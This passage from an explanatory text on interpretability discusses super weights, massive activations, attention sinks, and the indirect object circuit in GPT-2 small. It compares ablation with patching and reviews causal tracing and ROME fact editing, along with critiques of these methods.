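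Some massive activations depend largely on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one of Llama-7B's billions of weights, in the MLP block of an early layer, and the model then produced gibberish. They call such a weight a *super weight*, and most of the models they examined have between one and three.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
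|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 |

The third row shows that size alone doesn't explain the super weight's importance, since some of the 7,000 weights were larger. For the last row, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, which shrinks the massive activation by 75%, and then restored the activation to its original value. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight acts only partly through the massive activation. The weight also affects the corresponding entry at every other token.

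A weight has the same value on every input, so it can't determine which of several answers a fixed model gives. Patching can't test it, because the clean and corrupted runs use the same weights. But Yu and colleagues report that super weights suppress stopwords (common words with little meaning, such as "the"), which sounds like a specific function. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

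Removing the super weight may make stopwords more likely only because it breaks the model. A model that can no longer use the context can do little more than predict common words, and stopwords are the most common. The experiment can't distinguish this from the super weight specifically suppressing stopwords. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the weight by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy, but they didn't measure whether different factors select different answers.

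Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, removing the super weights raised perplexity by a factor of 3,663. In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried.

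They then tested whether training super weights is a good way to change a model. They trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. Accuracy on a four-option science test fell from about 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64%. This agrees with the idea that parts a model depends on heavily may offer poor control over what it does. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so nearly all of the trained weights must have been other weights.

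### How massive activations create attention sinks

Most explanations of massive activations involve attention. The weights that a head assigns to the available tokens must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads put most of their weight on a token with little relevance, called an *attention sink*, which is often the first token in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B attention concentrates on exactly the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after the activations appear.

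A different group, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the one leads to the other in several Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks transform it in the same fixed way in every text. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP block strongly amplifies vectors that point in this direction and adds huge values to a few entries. Almost any token triggers this when it comes first, including 99.65% of the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B.
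3. The values remain in the residual stream, because later layers only add to it, until a block near the end adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.
4. In between, each block first normalises the vectors it receives, which turns the vector of the first token into nearly the same vector in every text.
5. The key that a head computes from this vector is therefore nearly constant too. Some heads have queries that match it better than they match the other keys, and these heads put most of their attention on the first token.

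The normalisation in step 4 explains much of the contrast between zero and mean ablation. Leaving aside some learned scaling factors, it divides a vector by its length and multiplies by the square root of the number of entries:

normalised **h** = √d · **h** / ‖**h**‖

Each vector in LLaMA2-7B has d = 4,096 entries, so √d is 64. If two entries are 2,557 and −1,507 and the others are small, the vector's length is about 2,968. Normalisation multiplies each entry by √d and divides it by the length, so the two large entries become 55.1 and −32.5, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Making both massive activations 5% larger would also increase the length by 5%, so their normalised values would not change. But setting both to zero makes the length small, and normalisation then enlarges the remaining entries until their typical size (the root mean square) is 1. The heads then receive an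 ordinary vector full of details about the first word, instead of one that was the same in every text.

The sink tokens also make almost the same contribution to the heads' output at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this in LLaMA2-7B by separating that contribution from the contribution of all other tokens. It therefore acts like a bias, a fixed number added to the result. They also trained a small model, GPT-2, with explicit biases built into its attention, and it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. The same change did not prevent them in a LLaMA-type model with a billion weights, where Owen and colleagues measured a largest activation of 1,512, compared with 1,416 without the change.

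Researchers still disagree about how the activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer, and attributes them to the combination of that layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an existing explanation holds for only a few models. According to this paper, the massive activations appear once a single entry in the input to the MLP block is large enough (or small enough, in some models).

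### Whether they do more than enable

Whether a massive activation drives behaviour or only enables it depends on which effect we are explaining. If the effect is the model's answer to a question about the capital of France, a massive activation at the first token is a constant background condition. If the effect is where a head directs its attention, we are comparing tokens with and without massive activations, and the activation helps determine which token becomes the sink. The same activation may have no influence on which capital the model names.

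Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide evidence that attention sinks have a more active function. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

| Change to the design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Different normalisation, with a separate step for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
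| Gate that depends on the current text | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| No training on predictions early in a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With different normalisation, the model keeps its attention sinks but has almost no massive activations, so the sinks don't require them. The researchers also tested gates, which scale the output of attention up or down. A gate whose setting depends on the text nearly eliminated the sinks, while a gate with a fixed setting made little difference. They conclude that sinks normally adjust the output of attention to suit the text, as the first gate does. The more attention a head puts on the sink, the less it contributes about the text, because a head that puts 90% of its attention there has only 10% left for other tokens.

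On this account, the massive activation is still an enabler, because it provides a constant place for attention to go. But the amount of attention a head puts there can change with the text, so that amount could help drive the output. The experiment does not show that it does, because it compares separately trained models. The researchers did not change the attention to a sink on a particular prompt and check whether the model's answer changed.

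In the last row of the table, training only on predictions that come after at least 1,024 tokens of text made sinks much rarer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads focus attention on nearby words by reducing the influence of distant ones, which matters most for predictions with a short context. Massive activations became ten times larger in the same model, which is further evidence that they can vary independently of sinks.

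### Sudden silencing and permanent damage in songbirds

These retrained models did well without massive activations, although removing these activations from a finished model can destroy it. Neuroscientists found a similar discrepancy in zebra finches. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiments, which Hu and colleagues use as a warning. Suddenly silencing Nif, a song region that sends signals to another song region, HVC, disrupted the birds' song. After permanent damage to Nif, some of the earliest songs were also badly degraded, as the blog post *This week in neuroblunders optogenetics* (2015) points out, but the birds recovered.

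If Nif held the only copy of the song's pattern, destroying it permanently should have done more harm than silencing it temporarily. The recovery therefore supports the view of Hu and colleagues that sudden silencing mainly disturbs downstream circuits, at least until they adjust. Zeroing a massive activation can mislead in the same way. Later layers developed with this activation present, and the model's collapse shows that they depend on it but doesn't show that the activation contains the knowledge the model loses.

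Sudden interference does not always have such dramatic effects. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb the connections from Nif to HVC for a fifth of a second while four birds were singing, and found no measurable change in the song. Briefly disturbing one pathway is much milder than silencing a region, so this does not contradict Otchy and colleagues, but it shows that the conclusion can depend on how the researcher intervenes.

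Recovery can also mislead. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques, describes two brain structures that can each produce rapid eye movements. Animals recover quickly from damage to either one, but not from damage to both, so a researcher who damaged only one might wrongly conclude that it had no role. The brain may also reorganise itself. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, although some features of their brain activity remained abnormal.

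A language model under test cannot recover in this way. Its weights are fixed and it processes each new text from the same starting state, so a model whose massive activations are set to zero will fail on the thousandth text as it did on the first. Self-repair can offset part of a loss within a single run, but the network does not adapt over days. A model's failure to recover is therefore not evidence that the missing part was a driver, since a bird that could not adapt might also never sing properly again after losing an enabler.

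The closest counterpart to recovery is further training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which is more like raising a bird without Nif than damaging an adult bird's brain. A closer comparison would be to zero the massive activations in a trained model, continue training it briefly and measure how quickly its performance returned. A quick return would suggest that later layers had only needed to adjust to the missing level.

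The network is easier to study than the bird in one respect, because a researcher can hold an activation at its usual average while removing all its variation. To do the same in a finch, an experimenter would have to keep Nif's input to HVC at its average level while removing the changes that accompany each part of the song. If the bird still sang normally, that would be good evidence that HVC needs the input but not its pattern. Temporarily silencing Nif removes both, as zero ablation does in a network.

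## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Unlike massive activations, which hardly change from text to text, most attention heads behave differently depending on the text. Several heads may also do the same job, which makes it harder to tell which ones drive the model's answer. The best-known attempt to do this for a single task is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper identifies 26 heads that together supply the missing last word in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

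The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The other name, "John", is the subject and appears twice. The researchers generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. The model can prefer the indirect object to the subject without predicting it, and the indirect object's average probability was 49%. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for this model, 79.7%.

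A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### What each class of heads does

The heads fall into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John".

| Class | Number of heads | What they do in the example |
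|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", store the fact that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to "went", where the previous token heads stored "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
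| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying of names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call *path patching*. They first ran the model on a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They then gave one head its activation from that run and held all other heads at their original activations, so the change could reach the output only directly or through MLP blocks. This is closer to Woodward's definition of a direct cause than ordinary patching is, because the change can't pass through later heads.

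Path patching identified three heads, called name movers, that raise the logit difference. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the indirect object, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. A separate test simulated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

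Applying the same technique to the name movers' queries identified the S-inhibition heads. Applying it one step further back identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and another step back identified the previous token heads.

### Which heads determine the answer

The strongest evidence about which components drive the behaviour concerns the S-inhibition heads. One signal in their output identifies the repeated name, and another indicates whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching these heads with their activations from specially built prompts. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name as the original prompt but puts it in the other position. The table shows the logit difference after each patch, where a positive number means that "Mary" has a higher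 logit than "John".

| | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated repeated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" as the repeated name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John". A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99N

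P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. N is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary".

Patching shows that the S-inhibition heads are drivers, because a model that receives both signals reversed favours the other name nearly as strongly as it favoured the original one, rather than breaking down. Ablation could not have shown this. When the researchers removed all four heads from the circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24, which left the model with almost no preference between the names, but removing an enabler could have the same effect.

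The position signal has only two states in these prompts, so its fine-grained specificity is at most 1 bit, even though the templates draw on 100 names. The name movers supply the name by copying whatever is at the position they attend to. This is a real example of the arrangement imagined earlier, in which one component selects which of two names another component copies. Averaging over many random names would therefore hide the position signal's influence.

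The duplicate token and induction heads are the source of the position signal. Patching in their activations from prompts with the position reversed lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their activations from prompts that repeat a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

If repetition drives the answer, changing the prompt alone should also be able to mislead the model. The researchers inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part of the prompt about John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on a similar set of ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have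 thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

### What averaging leaves in place

To check that the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues removed all the others by mean ablation, replacing each activation with its average over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names. They chose this over zero ablation, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

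Averages taken from ordinary task prompts, in which one name always appears twice, would still encode that a name is repeated, so the ablation would leave in place some of the information it was meant to remove. Averaging across templates would lose grammatical information, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

But this method also preserves the contribution of heads that respond only to the template. Suppose a head detects that a name should follow "gave a drink to". Its output is nearly the same for every set of names, so replacing that output with its average changes almost nothing. The method therefore leaves the head out of the circuit, even if the model would perform very badly without it.

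With every other head's output fixed at its template average, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is good evidence that the circuit's 26 heads supply most of what varies with the names. The experiment doesn't test whether they could complete the sentence by themselves, because the other heads' averages still provide whatever the template requires.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. They consider it important but don't want to count it as part of the indirect object circuit, and they recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels the head's contribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to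 include the mechanism that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the right name.

The circuit also relies on every MLP block in the model, because Wang and colleagues left these intact. In a separate experiment they mean-ablated the blocks one at a time. Ablating most of them had little effect, but without the first block the model preferred the wrong name. Mean ablation leaves any constant contribution in place, so the damage must come from losing something that varies with the prompt, presumably information about the names. The first block therefore evidently carries information that determines the answer and isn't only an enabler, although Zhang and Nanda note that it strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

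### An enabler and two redundant drivers

Several classes in the circuit contain heads that do the same job, and this redundancy can hide a driver from ablation. A logical formula is enough to show how:

y = g AND (a OR b)

Each component is either on (1) or off (0), and the output *y* is 1 if *g* is on and at least one of *a* and *b* is on. On the clean prompt all three are on, so the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt only *g* is on, so the output is 0. In this comparison *g* is an enabler, because it is on for both prompts, while *a* and *b* are drivers. The table shows the output after an intervention on one component.

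| Intervention | On *g* | On *a* | On *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (starts at 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising (starts at 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation of the clean run (starts at 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation finds only the enabler, *g*, because *a* and *b* can each replace the other. Denoising finds only the drivers, *a* and *b*, because turning on either one restores the output, whereas *g* was already on. Noising finds none of the three, because the clean run's output changes only if *a* and *b* are both switched off.

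The enabler has the more stable effect, as with the radio's switch. Changing *g* makes a difference in three of the four combinations of *a* and *b*, while changing *a* makes a difference in only one of the four combinations of *g* and *b*.

Noising can find components that denoising misses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare an OR gate with an AND gate, which needs two components to be on. If both are off on the corrupted prompt, denoising only one has no effect, while noising either one changes the output. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because the head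 supplies only "Nobel" and the neuron also needs "Peace".

In an AND gate, patching a component may leave the output unchanged even though the component contains the relevant information, because that information has no effect without a second component. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, is therefore wrong about AND gates when it interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere in the model.

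### Heads that take over from other heads

The three name movers are the heads that do most to raise the logit of the right name. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started to copy the name instead. The researchers selected eight of these as backup name movers, using a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and one is biased towards copying "John".

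The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. They lowered the model's score for "Mary" by less once the name movers were removed, and one of them began to raise it. Nobody knows exactly why the model compensates in this way. The researchers suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

This is an example of self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the "Hydra effect" in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, they found that later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models processing ordinary text and found that self-repair was usually incomplete and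 varied considerably between prompts. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller argues that redundancy is a general problem for counterfactual tests, which check whether an effect would disappear without a given cause. When several causes are each sufficient for the effect, he argues, these tests can miss some of them. In the formula above, the clean output of 1 does not depend on *a* or *b* individually, but it would be odd to say that neither contributed to it.

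Backup heads only partly fit the OR gate comparison that Heimersheim and Nanda find helpful. In the formula, *a* and *b* are both on in the clean run, but a backup head contributes little until something removes the name movers, so denoising has little to transfer from its clean activation. Denoising could therefore find the name movers and miss their backups, which seems right for the intact model, where the backups hardly affect the answer. Once the name movers are gone, the backups become drivers, so an ablation can change which components drive the behaviour while the researcher is trying to identify them.

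The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the circuit's 26 heads alone form about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. If their circuit were complete, removing any subset of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. The effects were roughly equal for randomly chosen subsets, but a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the full model's. The full model must therefore contain other components that can perform part of the circuit's function.

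The 87% figure would not have revealed this problem, because a circuit can come close to the model's average performance while leaving out components that matter when others fail. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads was only 0.1 away from the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

Zhang and Nanda asked how many of these heads a researcher would find by patching one head at a time. They corrupted the prompt in two ways. In one version they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and in the other they added random noise to the vector that represents the second "John". A head counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. These are the results when they measured the probability of the right name:

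| Class | Found after swapping the name | Found after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the original circuit, but each list misses important ones. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers. They think this corruption shows where the model processes the names themselves, while changing the second "John" shows where it determines which name is the indirect object.

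Heimersheim and Nanda list further corruptions of this kind. For example, replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Alice", reveals components that respond to a name appearing twice. This repetition is a background condition in all ordinary task prompts, but the replacement removes it from one of the two prompts being compared.

Noise is a riskier corruption because it can damage enablers along with the information it is meant to remove. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the indirect object. After the swap they did the same with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a patch score of 1.04). It recovered only about half after noise (0.49), because the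 S-inhibition heads control the answer only when the name movers can respond to them.

The choice of output measure also affects which heads are found. Patching in the clean activation of a negative name mover should make the right name less probable, but this probability is only 3% after the swap, so it can't fall by more than 3 percentage points. One of the two negative heads lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 needed to count as found. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and Zhang and Nanda found both heads with that measure.

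### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The figure of 87% is equally sensitive to method. Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the original circuit with small changes:

- When they ablated individual connections between components, not whole heads, the score rose substantially. In the version that best matches the original hypothesis, the typical score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
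- When they used activations from another random prompt in place of averages, the score fell.
- When they ablated the heads outside the circuit in the same way but no longer spared the circuit's heads at particular words, it also fell.
- When they averaged over more prompts, the score rose. The original study used only about seven prompts per template.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second would have given a much higher score. Scores on individual prompts vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches the model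 on average may therefore describe many single prompts badly.

A score can exceed 100% when the ablation removes components that normally reduce the preference, such as the negative name movers, so such a score does not mean that the circuit is unusually good.

Disagreements of this kind are hard to settle in GPT-2 because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the program uses from one connection is the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so the connection is an enabler. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones and has no effect.

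An earlier study counted this connection as part of the correct circuit when it tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resample ablation or an approximation to it. The methods appeared to fail because they missed a component that their interventions could not affect. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under resample ablation, and adjusted two of the methods to test connections, all three identified it perfectly. They conclude that defining a correct circuit requires specifying the ablation method as well as the set of prompts.

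Li and Janson's *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the best average performance, which minimises the damage caused by an unsuitable replacement value. This tests more fairly whether a model needs the information that the component carries. But it can't find an enabler with a constant output, because that output is one of the available constants, and using it as the replacement changes nothing.

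### Why neither method can stand in for the other

All of these experiments changed the measurements by changing the method. Khemais, the sole author of a recent preprint, gives a formula for how patching and ablation differ even when a researcher applies both to the same component and input. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, starts from a simplified network in which each component adds something to the residual stream:

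F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ

Here *x* is the input and F₀(x) is the contribution of everything except the components under study. Component *i* always writes in the same direction, vᵢ, and the number αᵢ(x) is how strongly it writes on this input. The network chooses between two answers according to whether a score is positive or negative:

s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b

The function ψ is linear and *b* is a constant. If βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ), then each unit of αᵢ changes the score by βᵢ.

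Now take two inputs, x_A with a positive score and x_B with a negative one. A researcher can patch component *i* from x_A into the run on x_B, or ablate it in the run on x_B. The score on x_B changes as follows:

patching: βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B))

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(x_B)

The patching effect depends on how much the component's activity differs between the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends on how active the component is on one of them. In either case, the answer changes only if the effect brings the score above zero. Neither effect limits the size of the other, so patching a component can change the answer even if ablating it does not.

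The example in the proof needs only two components. Each contributes −0.5 to the score on x_B and 1 on x_A, so the total scores are −1 and 2. Patching either component raises the score on x_B by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating either one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Conversely, patching a component that contributes −3 on both inputs has no effect, but ablating it raises the score by 3.

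Mean ablation works like patching in this model but has half the effect, because replacing a component's activity with its average over the two inputs moves it halfway from one value to the other.

The formula *g* AND (*a* OR *b*) fits the model if we write it as a score, with an output of 1 whenever the score is positive:

s = 2g + a + b − 2.5

The score is 1.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one. Denoising *a* adds 1 and makes the score positive. Ablating *a* in the clean run subtracts 1, but the score only falls to 0.5, so the output doesn't change. Ablating *g* subtracts 2, which does change the output. The effect of *a* is the same size in both tests, but only denoising it changes the output, because the clean score is further from zero than the corrupted one. A researcher who recorded the score itself would notice that ablating *a* reduced it, which is one reason Heimersheim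 and Nanda prefer continuous measures when searching for a circuit.

The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the contributions add up, the score is a linear function of the total, and removing one component leaves the others unchanged. The last assumption rules out self-repair, so backup heads are not the only possible reason for a small ablation effect. In a real transformer, self-repair and the cause described by the theorem can occur together. Khemais reports that Gong and colleagues (2026) found in nine models that ablation can activate dormant backup components and distort estimates of which parts matter.

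Real networks also break the assumptions in other ways. For example, removing a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction in five small transformers, using 39 ablations. The larger the interaction was, the less often the simplified model predicted the network's answer (a rank correlation of −0.83).

In a further experiment, Khemais found the predicted disagreement in a trained network. The network had to look up a value under a key, and a marker indicated whether the prompt showed the key itself or a coded version. Patching the output of the first MLP block between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. When Khemais ablated the corresponding part of the weights, the network still answered 57% of the prompts correctly. Nearly all of its errors came from using the coded key without decoding it, so it could still look up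 values. This result covers one component in a small network trained on an artificial task, and it does not show how often the two methods disagree in larger models.

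## Factual recall and model editing

Large language models may also recall facts by looking up a value under a key. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where this happens in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They traced which activations carry a fact towards the answer, then changed the weights at that location. The model gave a new answer, which seemed to confirm that the old one had come from there. Later experiments cast doubt on this inference.

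### Causal tracing

Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising in which noise replaces the second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual variation in such vectors, so the model will probably lose the answer.
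3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state (the residual stream at one token after one layer) to its stored value.

The effect of a state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

effect = P("Seattle", noise with one state restored) − P("Seattle", noise only)

Meng and colleagues measured this for every token and layer on 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected so close to the answer, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. Most of this effect came from MLP blocks. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

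A restored state might help only because it contains the subject's name, which later layers could use to find the answer. To check this, the researchers restored a state as before but fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing attention instead made no such difference. The early states therefore seem to work through the middle MLP blocks. One weakness of the test is that it replaces the MLP blocks' contribution with what they compute from a garbled subject, which may work against the restored state.

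Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP blocks store facts. When one of them receives a vector representing the Space Needle, it adds what the model has learned about the Space Needle, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. If this is right, the blocks are drivers with high fine-grained specificity, because they produce different answers for different subjects.

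### Rewriting a fact

To test the inference, the researchers developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix in one MLP block. The matrix *W* turns the block's hidden activations **x** into its output, *W***x**. ROME adds a small correction to *W*, so that the output becomes

*W***x** + (**b**·**x**)**a**

The number **b**·**x** is large when the subject is the Space Needle and small for most other subjects. The vector **a** makes the model more likely to give a new answer, such as "Paris".

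Meng and colleagues tried thousands of such edits on GPT-2 XL. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. The edits had little effect on similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same. The model preferred the right answer for these subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining of one layer also changed the answer in 100% of cases, but accuracy on similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

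Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This matched the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took it as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing results do not predict where edits work

The match was between tracing effects and edit success averaged across facts. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a particular fact is no better for editing that fact than any other layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

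They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could recall. For each fact they traced the MLP blocks, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and recorded the strongest effect across all tokens as the layer's result. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They measured success with a *rewrite score*, which is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

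Layers with a strong tracing effect did not reliably have high rewrite scores, as they should if editing works best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

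This result calls for some caution because ROME almost always worked. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for the success of edits on reworded prompts, where scores left more room for variation. There, the choice of layer explained 28% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 30%.

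Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. In one of these, called fact forcing, the model must learn to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The table shows their results for retraining five adjacent layers, the same number they restored in tracing.

| Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Variation explained by layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
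| Insert a false answer | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Restore the answer the model gave under noise | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the right answer | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the right answer | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Force the right answer despite noise | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it added only about 3 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zero ablation, and when they considered only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They tested short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so other kinds of knowledge and larger models may behave differently.

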